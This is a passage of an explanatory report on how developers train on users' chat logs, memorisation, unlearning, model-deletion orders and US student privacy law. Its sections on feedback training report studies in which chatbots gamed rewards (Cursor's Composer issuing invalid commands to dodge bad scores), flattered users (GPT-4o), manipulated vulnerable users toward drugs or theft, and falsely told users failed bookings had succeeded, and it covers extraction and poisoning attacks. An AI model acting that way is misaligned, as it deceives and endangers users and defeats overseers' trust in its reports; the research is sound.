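Suppose a consumer chatbot had given the tenant the wrong eviction deadline, and she had replied that her notice had a different date. Developers publish few details of their methods, but research papers and company posts describe the steps her chat would probably go through.

The developer first leaves out chats it isn't allowed to use, such as those of consumers who have opted out (with exceptions for feedback and flagged chats). It then looks for chats that a model could learn from. Most messages contain no feedback on the previous reply. *WildReward* (2026) used a model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82% expressed no feedback, while 17% were negative, for instance because they pointed out an error. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counted messages that clarified a request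 as feedback. By this measure, 26.5% of user messages in the public WildChat collection contained feedback on a reply that had fallen short, and only 1.25% contained praise.

Software then removes personal details. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI uses a small model called Privacy Filter to find names, dates, account numbers and email addresses. In April 2026, OpenAI released a version that anyone can use. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), the company trained the model on public and synthetic text. As with other de-identified logs, what remains of the tenant's chat might still identify her.

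The developer can turn what remains into training data in several ways. It can pair the tenant's question with a correct answer for the model to imitate. It can have a model rewrite the bad reply using her correction, and record the new version as better than the old one. If she clicked thumbs-down, the developer can combine her click with millions of others to train a "reward model", which predicts how users would rate any reply.

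In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies to many prompts. Reward models and other checks score the replies, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scores for whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weight OpenAI gives each score affects how the finished model behaves.

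Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs automated tests and has its staff talk to the model. It then gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how they use it. These new logs help OpenAI decide whether to release the model to everyone else.

### Training a chatbot or a classifier

Chat logs can be used to train both chatbots and safety classifiers. A chatbot might repeat part of a user's message that it was trained on. A safety classifier produces only a score or a label, so nobody can get it to recite the message by talking to it.

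A user could reasonably agree to have their conversations train safety classifiers but not improve the product, or the other way round. Someone who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might want their words to help a classifier detect when someone else is in danger, but not to help a company sell a better product. Someone who distrusts monitoring might prefer the reverse. Anthropic doesn't offer this choice, because a single setting covers both improving Claude and strengthening its safeguards.

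Separate settings would need a clear definition of safety training, as would a legal exception for misuse monitoring. For example, teaching a chatbot to respond well to a suicidal user makes people safer, but it also changes the general model.

### Evidence that logs help

Jin and colleagues tested whether a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, could learn from ordinary WildChat conversations. When a user had asked for a change, the model rewrote its reply, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrite. Another AI model then compared its replies with ChatGPT's original ones in later conversations from 100 users. Its replies won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. In a smaller study with ten human judges, the trained model beat the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

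Most of the improvement didn't depend on the users' feedback. A version that rewrote its replies without seeing the feedback won 46.3% of comparisons, so the feedback accounted for about six of the 20 points gained. Filtering mattered more than feedback, since the gain fell from more than 20 points to 2.5 when Jin and colleagues skipped the step that discards poor rewrites and low-quality examples.

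Code editors provide a clearer signal, because the software can record whether a programmer keeps the code it suggests. The editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, minus 0.25 when the user rejects it, and nothing when Tab stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

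0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a live comparison in which Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, and the company gives no margin of error.

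Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and corrected the reward. They argue that cheating is more likely to be caught when real users are trying to get something done. This argument is more convincing for code than for personal advice, because a programmer soon finds out when a program doesn't run, but someone given bad advice in a flattering tone may be pleased with it.

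### When users reward the wrong thing

Meta tried training on the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples and used its score, weighted differently each time, to train three chatbots. They then compared the chatbots on at least a million prompts each from real users. A separate reward model, based on experts' judgments, measured helpfulness.

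| Weight given to hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

When Meta gave hearts the most weight in training, its chatbot received 280 more hearts per million replies, but its helpfulness score fell by a sixth. The chatbot said goodbye more often because people tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell in reply to every message.

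Heart reactions from users increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model tended to score refusals low even when refusing was right, and it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. This is unsurprising, because a tenant who doesn't know the law may well give a heart to a friendly reply that states the wrong deadline.

OpenAI had a similar problem with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

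Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' approval, then began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. A trial that measures whether people like a model can't be relied on to catch flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't say how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone.

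*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more extreme behaviour in chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users, who were played by other AI models. In a therapy setting, some of these users were gullible and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs or steal. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, where users couldn't see that a booking had failed, the chatbot learned to tell them it had succeeded.

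The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, improved the therapy chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but otherwise made little difference to its behavior. When a second model discarded harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of their trips instead. The researchers decided how the gullible users would respond, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but provides little evidence of how often it would happen with real people.

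Real people's judgments show a milder preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. The researchers measured the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the alternative did, and the share in which it agreed less. The first share was larger by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. People often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is harmless.

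But the datasets differed when the user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. The margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the reply they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Ratings from a chatbot's own users are probably closer to the Chatbot Arena votes.

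Even a slight preference for agreement can affect training. According to the mathematical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training pushes a model towards endorsing the user's belief if replies that do so earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. In the paper's experiments, such gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

### What developers have changed

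After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block one, even if users liked the model.

Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a click. Companies can observe whether someone comes back, but Han and colleagues warn that return visits are difficult to predict from individual replies. Return visits may also be the wrong target, because a lonely person who has come to depend on a chatbot comes back every day.

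Researchers have proposed more direct corrections. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty for agreement that stops training from making the model agree more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest collecting judgments from a more representative group of people and rebalancing the data, so that training doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

Neither approach deals with chatbots that look up facts about the user during a conversation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A stored log can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic even if the developer never trains on it.

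### What a model can repeat

Training makes tiny adjustments to billions of numbers, and every example affects the same numbers, so a developer can't search a trained model for old chats as it could search a folder. Yet models can sometimes reproduce long passages they learned from. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting two whole novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

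The researchers tried only fourteen books, and a private chat is a different case. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises research finding that models memorise a text more when the training data contain many copies of it. Famous novels are quoted and copied all over the internet, while the tenant's chat would normally appear once.

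Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied the later stages of training, where developers are more likely to use chats. They gave open models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and had them continue the text. The models often produced questions and answers very close to their training examples. Software that looks for matching strings of text missed most of these because small details had changed, and the researchers estimate that it undercounts memorisation at least tenfold. In one case, the model changed the incorrect answer options in a multiple-choice maths question but kept almost everything else. Similarly, a chat about a rare illness would be just as recognisable if a model reproduced it with only the patient's age changed.

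The method requires control of the marker, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally allow, and the examples it recovered were mostly exercises rather than private conversations. Researchers could also mistake a good guess for a memory, since a model can complete "I've had a headache for three" with "weeks" without having memorised anyone's chat. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that researchers should check how readily a model produces similar text that wasn't in its training data.

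A malicious user can make leaks more likely. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, found that a few dozen corrupted examples among the contributed chats could more than triple the rate at which a model revealed other contributors' text. The best filter they tried missed most of the corrupted examples. They used maths and reasoning problems, but the result is a good reason to remove personal details before training rather than rely on the model not revealing them.

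Training can also weaken privacy even if the model never repeats its training data. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that shared users' information where it didn't belong after being trained on harmless emotional-support conversations. People who agreed to contribute those conversations would have made the model less safe for people who confided in it later.

### Removing a chat from a model

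"Machine unlearning" means trying to remove the effect of particular training data from a model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use the term too loosely. Unlearning chats succeeds only if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on the same data without those chats.

Retraining from scratch would meet this standard, but no developer could afford to do it for every deletion request. Most methods that researchers call unlearning instead train the model to refuse certain questions or make certain answers less likely. Rewording a question or asking it in another language is often enough to bring the answer back. Refusing to discuss eviction deadlines also doesn't meet the standard, because a model that had never been trained on the tenant's chat could still give some information about them.

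Developers often compress a model by rounding off its numbers, which makes it cheaper to run but can bring back deleted content. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found that strong compression restored content in models that had passed deletion tests, while milder compression did not. None of the seven methods they tested deleted content thoroughly while also keeping the model useful and withstanding compression. They propose a training method that takes compression into account.

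A developer can leave a deleted chat out of the training data for its next model and eventually retire the old one. This works only if the new model doesn't learn from the old one's output. Developers often train one model on another's replies, which is called distillation, and Barbero and colleagues point out that this can pass on parts of the original training data.

### Orders to delete models

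A regulator can require a company to delete an entire model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019. Its settlement over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data covered algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from illegally collected data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, ninety days to delete models it had developed with users' data. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction", according to the Harvard JOLT Digest. In earlier cases Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms built with the data.

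Deleting personal data and the models trained on them can take years, as a case settled in March 2026 shows. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about 3 million of its users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid included no fine, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, and the agency didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April, twelve years after receiving the photos, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted models trained on them.

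Regulators and litigants have since sought this remedy for a wider range of harms, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. It suits a small model built mainly on data the company shouldn't have had. Deleting a general chatbot because the company unlawfully used some chats to train it would take it away from hundreds of millions of people. A regulator would probably hesitate to do that, and the developer would know it. The remedy also doesn't help someone who agreed to training and later changed their mind, because the company hasn't broken the law.

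### If people in crisis opt out

People may be most likely to opt out of training when their chats are most sensitive. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 chats, each from a different user, and 2% of the chats concern a crisis such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. Of the users in crisis, 60% opt out, compared with 20% of everyone else.

| | Before opt-outs | After opt-outs |
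|---|---|---|
| Crisis chats | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Other chats | 980,000 | 784,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 792,000 |
| Crisis share | 2% | About 1% |

The developer could restore the 2% share by using each remaining crisis chat twice, but it would still have only 8,000 people's experiences to learn from. Variety matters in training data. Jin and colleagues got better results with a few conversations from each of 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from ten heavy users. Repeating chats also makes a model more likely to memorise them, so the people in crisis who had allowed training would face a greater risk of having their chats exposed than anyone else.

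Losing these chats would probably harm a safety classifier most, because it has to recognise the many ways people describe distress, and those who opt out may write differently from those who don't. The effect on a chatbot depends on how the developer uses the chats. A chatbot should learn more from good replies written by counsellors to 20,000 real messages than to 8,000. But training it on users' own ratings could make it worse. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users. If the developer trains on ratings, opting out might therefore protect people in crisis as a group.

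Developers could let people share their chats for safety training only. If half of the 12,000 people in crisis who opted out agreed to this, the classifier would have 14,000 crisis chats to learn from, and the chatbot would still have 8,000. Few people would look for the setting during a crisis, though, and a pop-up asking for their data at that moment would be cruel. Developers could ask when people open an account, or some weeks later.

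Developers could also pay people who have lived through a crisis to write or re-enact conversations. They would know what they were agreeing to and could leave out details about their families. But they may sound calmer describing the crisis to a researcher than they did at the time, and payment would attract some who need the money more than they want to revisit the experience.

Synthetic chats, written by a model, avoid exposing anyone, and they have worked for some purposes. Jin and colleagues trained a model with simulated users who only pointed out where its maths solutions went wrong, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But people in distress are much harder to imitate than people checking maths. Jackson and colleagues say that even in coding, simulating the user is harder than simulating the computer. A classifier trained on invented crises might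 miss indirect signs of distress, such as someone mentioning that they have given away their dog while asking about a spreadsheet.

A developer could sensibly train the classifier mostly on synthetic chats and use a smaller set of real ones, from people who had agreed to let their chats be used for safety, to check what it misses. Testing takes far fewer chats than training, and the test chats don't have to be used to train any model.

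### Whether logs protect large developers

Companies that already have many users may be able to improve their models faster, attract more users and collect still more logs. *RL in Real Life*, by the venture capital firm Greylock, calls a product that learns continuously from its users the "biggest self-reinforcing product moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors. This is an investor's opinion, but Meta's experiment gives an idea of the scale involved. Its reward model learned from 100,000 replies that had received hearts. At one heart per thousand replies, collecting that many takes about 100 million replies, which a new chatbot sending 10,000 a day would need about 27 years to produce.

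Cursor's method works best when the feedback is about the version of the model being trained, so the company has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions within hours. A competitor therefore couldn't fully catch up by buying old logs.

On the other hand, Cursor didn't need a popular general chatbot to get started. It built Composer on an open-source model and specialised it for the way programmers use its editor, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A company with many users in one field can therefore compete there. Jin and colleagues got their improvement from a public collection and fewer than 1,300 people, and careful filtering made more difference than the feedback did. Anthropic also succeeded before it trained on consumer chats by default.

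Keeping logs private may also not stop rivals from benefiting from them. Barbero and colleagues extracted about 930,000 examples from an open model and used them to train a second model, which performed about as well on most tests as a model trained on the original data. If the same could be done with a commercial chatbot, a rival could gain much of the benefit of its logs without holding them. A user who had allowed one company to train on their chats could not then know which other companies' models those chats had helped train.

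## How student privacy law divides control

Adults who let a chatbot company train on their conversations have little control over what happens to them afterwards. When a pupil uses a chatbot provided by their school, American law gives much of that control to the school. Schools have shared grades, health notes and disciplinary records with outside companies for decades. Federal law has never settled who owns these records, but it regulates who may read, share and use them.

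### What FERPA requires of schools

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers schools, districts and universities that receive federal education money. Its sponsor worried about "secret school records" that parents could neither see nor correct, according to *Statement of Cody Venzke* (2025), testimony to Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union.

The law protects "education records", which are records in any format that are directly related to a student and maintained by the school or someone acting for it. Notes that a teacher keeps privately as a memory aid don't count, and neither do records that a school police unit creates and keeps for law enforcement. This definition was still in force in July 2026, according to *What definitions apply to these regulations?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

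The regulations in the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* let either parent inspect a child's records, unless a court order or similar document takes that right away. The school has up to 45 days to comply, and it can't destroy a record while a request is pending. A parent who thinks a record is wrong, misleading or an invasion of the child's privacy can ask the school to change it, and can have a hearing if the school refuses. A parent who loses can still attach a statement, which the school has to include whenever it discloses the disputed passage. These rights pass to the student at 18 or at the start of college, whichever comes first. FERPA doesn't include a right to have a record deleted.

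A school normally needs a parent's written consent before it gives outsiders information that identifies a pupil. Most educational software relies on an exception for "school officials", which can include companies. The company must do a job that the school would otherwise give to its own staff, and must have a legitimate educational interest in the records. The school must directly control how the company uses and keeps the records, and the company can use them only for that job. Parents can't opt out.

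A school can have "direct control" of records that sit on the company's servers, as long as the school decides what happens to them, much as a European controller instructs a processor. The Privacy Technical Assistance Center, which advises schools for the Department of Education, says in *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014) that a contract will usually establish direct control. Even terms of service that someone at the school accepted with a click may be enough.

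The office later published model terms, the Privacy Technical Assistance Center's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2015). They reserve all rights in the data to the school and give the company a limited licence to do its job. Like the ownership clause in OpenAI's consumer terms, they divide rights only between the parties to the contract, so they don't take the copyright in an essay away from the pupil who wrote it.

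A company may share student records only on the school's behalf and under one of FERPA's exceptions. If it receives a subpoena, it must normally try to tell the parent before complying, so that the parent can object. The ChatGPT users whose chats OpenAI had to hand over in the newspapers' copyright case had no comparable right.

FERPA stops protecting information once a school or company has removed everything that identifies the pupil. Removing names isn't enough. Whoever releases the data has to judge that a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, couldn't identify the pupil, taking into account other available information. Clarke (2026), writing in a law journal, calls these requirements minimal. As written, they are stricter than that, but the company can make the judgement itself and nobody has to check it.

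In an emergency, a school can disclose student records without consent to anyone who needs them to protect a person's health or safety. The school must identify an "articulable and significant threat" and write down what it was and who received the records. The Department of Education won't overrule a decision that had a rational basis at the time. AI developers have no general duty to keep such a record when they report a user to the police.

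### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, applies to companies rather than schools. It covers companies that aim online services at children under 13 or know they are collecting information from a child that young. The company must get a parent's consent before collecting the information, and the parent can later review it, have it deleted and stop its further use.

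The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. Dupree and Bates (2026) warn in *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* that companies that haven't complied risk enforcement. A company needs separate parental consent before it discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explains in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that disclosure to train or develop AI is not integral. A company also can't turn a child away because the parent refused this consent.

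The amended rule bans companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. According to eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, a company must publish a written policy that gives its reasons for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it, but the rule doesn't set a maximum. Khan Academy, which runs the AI tutor Khanmigo, deletes chats after 365 days, according to Axios' *AI in education's potential privacy nightmare* (2025). Even a careful company has a reason to keep chats longer, because a tutor that has a record of a student's difficulties with fractions last year may teach better.

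COPPA fits schools awkwardly because it assumes a parent is there to consent. The Federal Trade Commission has long let schools consent on parents' behalf, but only if the company uses the information for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. In 2024 the agency proposed to write this into the rule. The proposal would have required contracts between companies and schools, which according to Zweifel-Keegan would have uniformly given schools control of the data. It would also have let a company use the data to improve the particular service the school had chosen.

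The FTC dropped these provisions in 2025 because the Department of Education was planning to amend FERPA and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. More than a year later, FERPA's definitions hadn't changed, so it remains unclear whether training an AI tutor on pupils' chats is an educational or a commercial purpose.

### California and New York

FERPA mostly binds schools, and COPPA protects only children under 13. States have tried to fill the gap, and California and New York took different approaches.

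California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, or SOPIPA, took effect in 2016, and more than 20 states have since copied parts of it. It directly binds companies that designed and marketed a service for schools and know that schools are its main users, whatever their contracts say. These companies can't sell pupils' information, use it to target advertisements, or build profiles of pupils for purposes unrelated to school. They must delete information under a school's control if the school asks. They can use pupils' information to improve their own service, but their contracts with suppliers must forbid the suppliers from using it for anything except the work they were hired to do.

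SOPIPA exempts services for the general public, so it doesn't protect a pupil who does homework on an ordinary ChatGPT account. A companion law comes closer to assigning ownership by requiring school contracts to state that pupil records remain the district's property and to explain how pupils can keep content they created.

New York's Education Law 2-d, from 2014, works mainly through the contract between the school and the company. The contract must include a security plan and specify what happens to the data when the contract ends. Companies have to encrypt pupils' data and report a breach to the school within seven days, and the state can bar violators from receiving pupils' data for up to five years. The law prohibits using identifiable data for commercial purposes, which the state's regulations define to include developing or improving products for students. Read literally, that would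 stop a company from using pupils' chats to train even its own AI tutor, a use SOPIPA seems to allow.

### The homework tutor again

K-12 Dive reports that the Department of Education has encouraged schools to spend federal grants on AI, including for tutoring, provided they comply with privacy law. Suppose the pupil who told a homework tutor that a parent had just lost their job is 11 years old. The district hired a vendor, which built the tutor on an AI developer's model.

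A pupil's chat with an AI is probably an education record, because the pupil's account ties it to one child and the vendor keeps it for the school district. But in 2002 the US Supreme Court held that papers pupils mark for each other aren't education records before the teacher collects them. It described education records as something a central custodian keeps, in a filing cabinet or a permanent database. In 2009 a federal court in California relied on that ruling to hold that emails about a pupil counted only if the school had put them in the pupil's file. A vendor could argue that chats it soon erases are more like emails the school never filed.

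The Privacy Technical Assistance Center's answer to whether FERPA protects information in online services is "It depends". If the tutor didn't require pupils to log in, FERPA might not cover their chats. It is even harder to say whether FERPA covers the developer's copy, because the developer doesn't know who the pupil is but could find out from the vendor.

If the chat is an education record, the powers over it probably divide like this:

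| Power | Who probably has it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Read | District and vendor staff with an educational reason; either parent on request | Whether the developer's reviewers have such a reason |
| Delete | The district, through its contract and state law | Whether a parent can use COPPA to delete a chat when the school gave the consent |
| Scan for danger | The vendor, if the district hired it to | Whether the developer may also scan for its own purposes |
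| Disclose | The district, or the vendor on its behalf, under FERPA's exceptions | Whether the developer can call the police without asking the district |
| Investigate | The district, using its own and the vendor's records | Whether it can get the developer's scores and the model's reasoning |
| Train | The vendor, to improve the tutor | Whether New York allows this, and whether anyone can properly de-identify a chat |

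A maths teacher reading a pupil's AI chats has an obvious reason to see where the pupil went wrong with fractions, but less reason to learn about a parent's job. FERPA requires schools to use reasonable methods to limit staff to the records they need, so a dashboard that shows every teacher every chat would be hard to justify.

The parent who lost the job can now see the log, and so can the other parent. This matters if the two are separated and only one knows about the job loss. Until the age of 18, the pupil has no right under FERPA to keep the chat from either parent. If the chat also mentions a classmate, the school should show the parents only the part about their own child.

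A pupil may ask a school's AI tutor about things they haven't raised at home, such as their gender, without realising that a parent can demand the transcript. Venzke notes that FERPA requires schools to show records to parents who ask, but not to volunteer what is in them. The U.S. Department of Education has reminded schools that parents must be able to review all of a child's records, and Education Week's *Student Privacy* reports that the federal government is increasingly citing student privacy laws in disputes with districts over gender identity.

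The district can hire the vendor to look for signs of danger, just as it could ask a counsellor to. The Privacy Technical Assistance Center accepts some scanning, for example to detect malware, but its model terms prohibit scanning to advertise to pupils or parents. The developer's misuse monitoring is harder to treat as work for the district, because it looks for violations of the developer's own rules. Its reviewers also don't answer to the district, so it is difficult to say that the district directly controls what they do with the chat.

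Suppose the chat had contained a threat to attack the school. FERPA's emergency exception lets the district tell the police, and the vendor could do so on the district's behalf. A developer that called the police on its own might violate the limits on sharing school records, though it could argue that it got the words from the pupil rather than from those records. Regulators are unlikely to punish a company for preventing a shooting, but the developer would face the same legal uncertainty if it reported a doubtful threat that turned out to be part of a story.

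If the tutor gave a pupil harmful advice, the district could investigate by asking the vendor for everything it holds. The model terms define the data to include metadata, such as times of use, and require the vendor to hand it all over on request. The terms also bind the vendor's subcontractors, but a developer could argue that its AI model's reasoning isn't the district's data.

Parents would be better placed than they are with a teenager's personal ChatGPT account, because they have a legal right to inspect the school's records. Those records would seem to include a danger score that the vendor attached to their child's chat. Parents may still have trouble getting the score, because according to Venzke, those who ask for records that technology companies hold are often "given the runaround".

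**Training.** The government's advice on reusing pupils' data predates ChatGPT by more than eight years. In one example, an online tutoring company collects details such as time online, success rates and keystrokes. The company can remove everything that identifies the pupils and use the rest to develop new products, unless its contract with the district forbids this. In another example, a provider of email and document software is allowed to use identifiable data to improve those same services.

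By that reasoning, the vendor could use the chat to improve the tutor, at least outside New York. It would need a parent's separate consent to give the developer an identifiable chat for training a general model. De-identifying the chat would remove that requirement, but conversations are much harder to de-identify than keystrokes.

### From inBloom to PowerSchool

inBloom was a nonprofit that offered states one shared store for pupils' records, so that schools and software companies wouldn't each need their own. The Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation gave it $100 million, and it launched in 2013. Its database had room for hundreds of facts about each child, including disciplinary history and disabilities. FERPA let states join without asking parents.

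Parents protested, and states withdrew one after another. In 2014 New York's legislature passed a package that created Education Law 2-d and ordered the state to stop sharing data with inBloom. Weeks later, inBloom announced that it would close. Nobody had shown that it lost or misused any records. Its supporters had legal permission but hadn't persuaded parents, who had no vote on the project and couldn't opt out.

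Schools kept sending similar records to commercial companies, with much less protest. One of them was PowerSchool, whose software holds enrolment records, grades and medical notes for schools across much of North America. In December 2024 a college student used a stolen login to enter its customer support system, which didn't require a second proof of identity. According to prosecutors, he took the data of more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete the data, but a few months later someone used the data to threaten individual districts. Toronto's school board found that the stolen records went back to 1985.

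Each district had what FERPA calls direct control of its records, but its contract couldn't stop a thief who got into the company's system. Districts could have limited the damage by having old records deleted, but many hadn't done so. Education Week's *Data Privacy* reports that a later cyberattack on Canvas, a platform that schools use for coursework, may have compromised data from millions of students.

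### Who enforces the rules

Pupils and parents can't sue a school for breaking FERPA, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains, so enforcement falls mainly to the Department of Education. The department's main sanction is to withhold federal money, which would hurt the pupils it was trying to protect, and it isn't known to have done this to any school in FERPA's first fifty years. If a company wrongly passes on student records, the district that supplied them must deny the company access to such records for at least five years, which could also leave the district without its timetabling software.

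The FTC has done more against companies. In 2023 it accused Edmodo, a classroom messaging service, of using children's information for advertising and leaving COPPA compliance to schools. Edmodo, which had already closed its American service, agreed to a $6 million penalty that it couldn't pay and to delete any models it had built with data it shouldn't have had. In December 2025 the FTC settled with Illuminate Education over a breach affecting about 10 million students. The hacker had used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. California, Connecticut and New York had collected $5.1 million from the company the month before.

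Both cases came years after the conduct in question. They also dealt with advertising and security, so they give little guidance on whether a company can train a model on what a child told it.

### Software that reads pupils' writing

Many American schools pay companies to scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of suicide, violence or abuse. One of the largest, Gaggle, has staff check what its software flags before alerting the school. The Associated Press found that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 about homework.

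One useful alert in three is a good rate when searching for rare events. But Gaggle's staff had already removed some false alarms, and a school may think a sad poem is worth discussing with a pupil who was never in danger. Officials in Lawrence say the alerts have let staff help pupils in time. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed such software in 2023 and found little evidence about how accurate it is or whether it prevents suicides.

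A mistaken flag can have serious consequences when the school passes it on to the police. In Tennessee, software flagged an offensive joke about killing people that a 13-year-old girl had typed while classmates were teasing her. The police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Someone who had read the surrounding messages or knew the children could have handled the joke as a school discipline matter.

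Scanning also creates a new collection of pupils' most private writing. In Vancouver, Washington, reporters who asked for records about the software received almost 3,500 documents written by pupils, which the school district had failed to redact. Some were about suicide and abuse at home. AI developers now let some businesses hold the flagged text themselves, but that arrangement wouldn't have prevented this, because the district was the customer and released the documents itself.

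### Employers and app makers

The best argument for giving control to the deployer is that, unlike the user, it can bargain, and organisations can bargain even better together. In September 2026 Microsoft accepted a national teachers' union's rules for data contracts, according to Education Week, and it was not the first technology company to do so. A deployer may also understand a chat better than the developer would, as when a teacher knows that the class is reading *Macbeth*.

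The deployer often has more power over the user than the developer does. OpenAI can close someone's account, whereas a school can exclude a pupil and an employer can take away someone's income. Deployers usually know the user's name, and they have their own reasons to read the chat.

FERPA gives schools this power but requires them to tell parents their rights every year, show them the records, hear their objections and limit which staff have access. A school also exists to educate the pupil, and in most places parents can vote out the board that runs it. American employers have no general federal duties of this kind towards staff whose chats they hold. Some states let employees see their personnel files, and California's privacy law covers workers, but in much of the country an employee couldn't demand a copy of their own conversations with the company's chatbot.

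The limits on vendors would transfer to workplaces most easily, because they don't depend on the user's age. A law could require everyone who handles a chat to use it only for the service the deployer bought, warn the user before answering a subpoena, and record the reason for any emergency disclosure. The right to inspect a log would work better for adults than for pupils, because adults wouldn't need someone else to exercise it for them and read their secrets in the process. The deployer's right to consent on the user's behalf shouldn't transfer. An employer can't claim to act for an adult the way a school can for a child of 11, and its interests may conflict with the employee's.

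Hospitals and law firms resemble schools more than most employers do, because they owe professional duties to the patients and clients who use their chatbots. The maker of a companion app usually owes its users little beyond what its own terms and ordinary consumer law require. Even if its contract gave it as much direct control over its AI developer as any school district has, it could still search the chats itself for ways to keep lonely users paying.

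## Data trusts and other ways to hold logs on users' behalf

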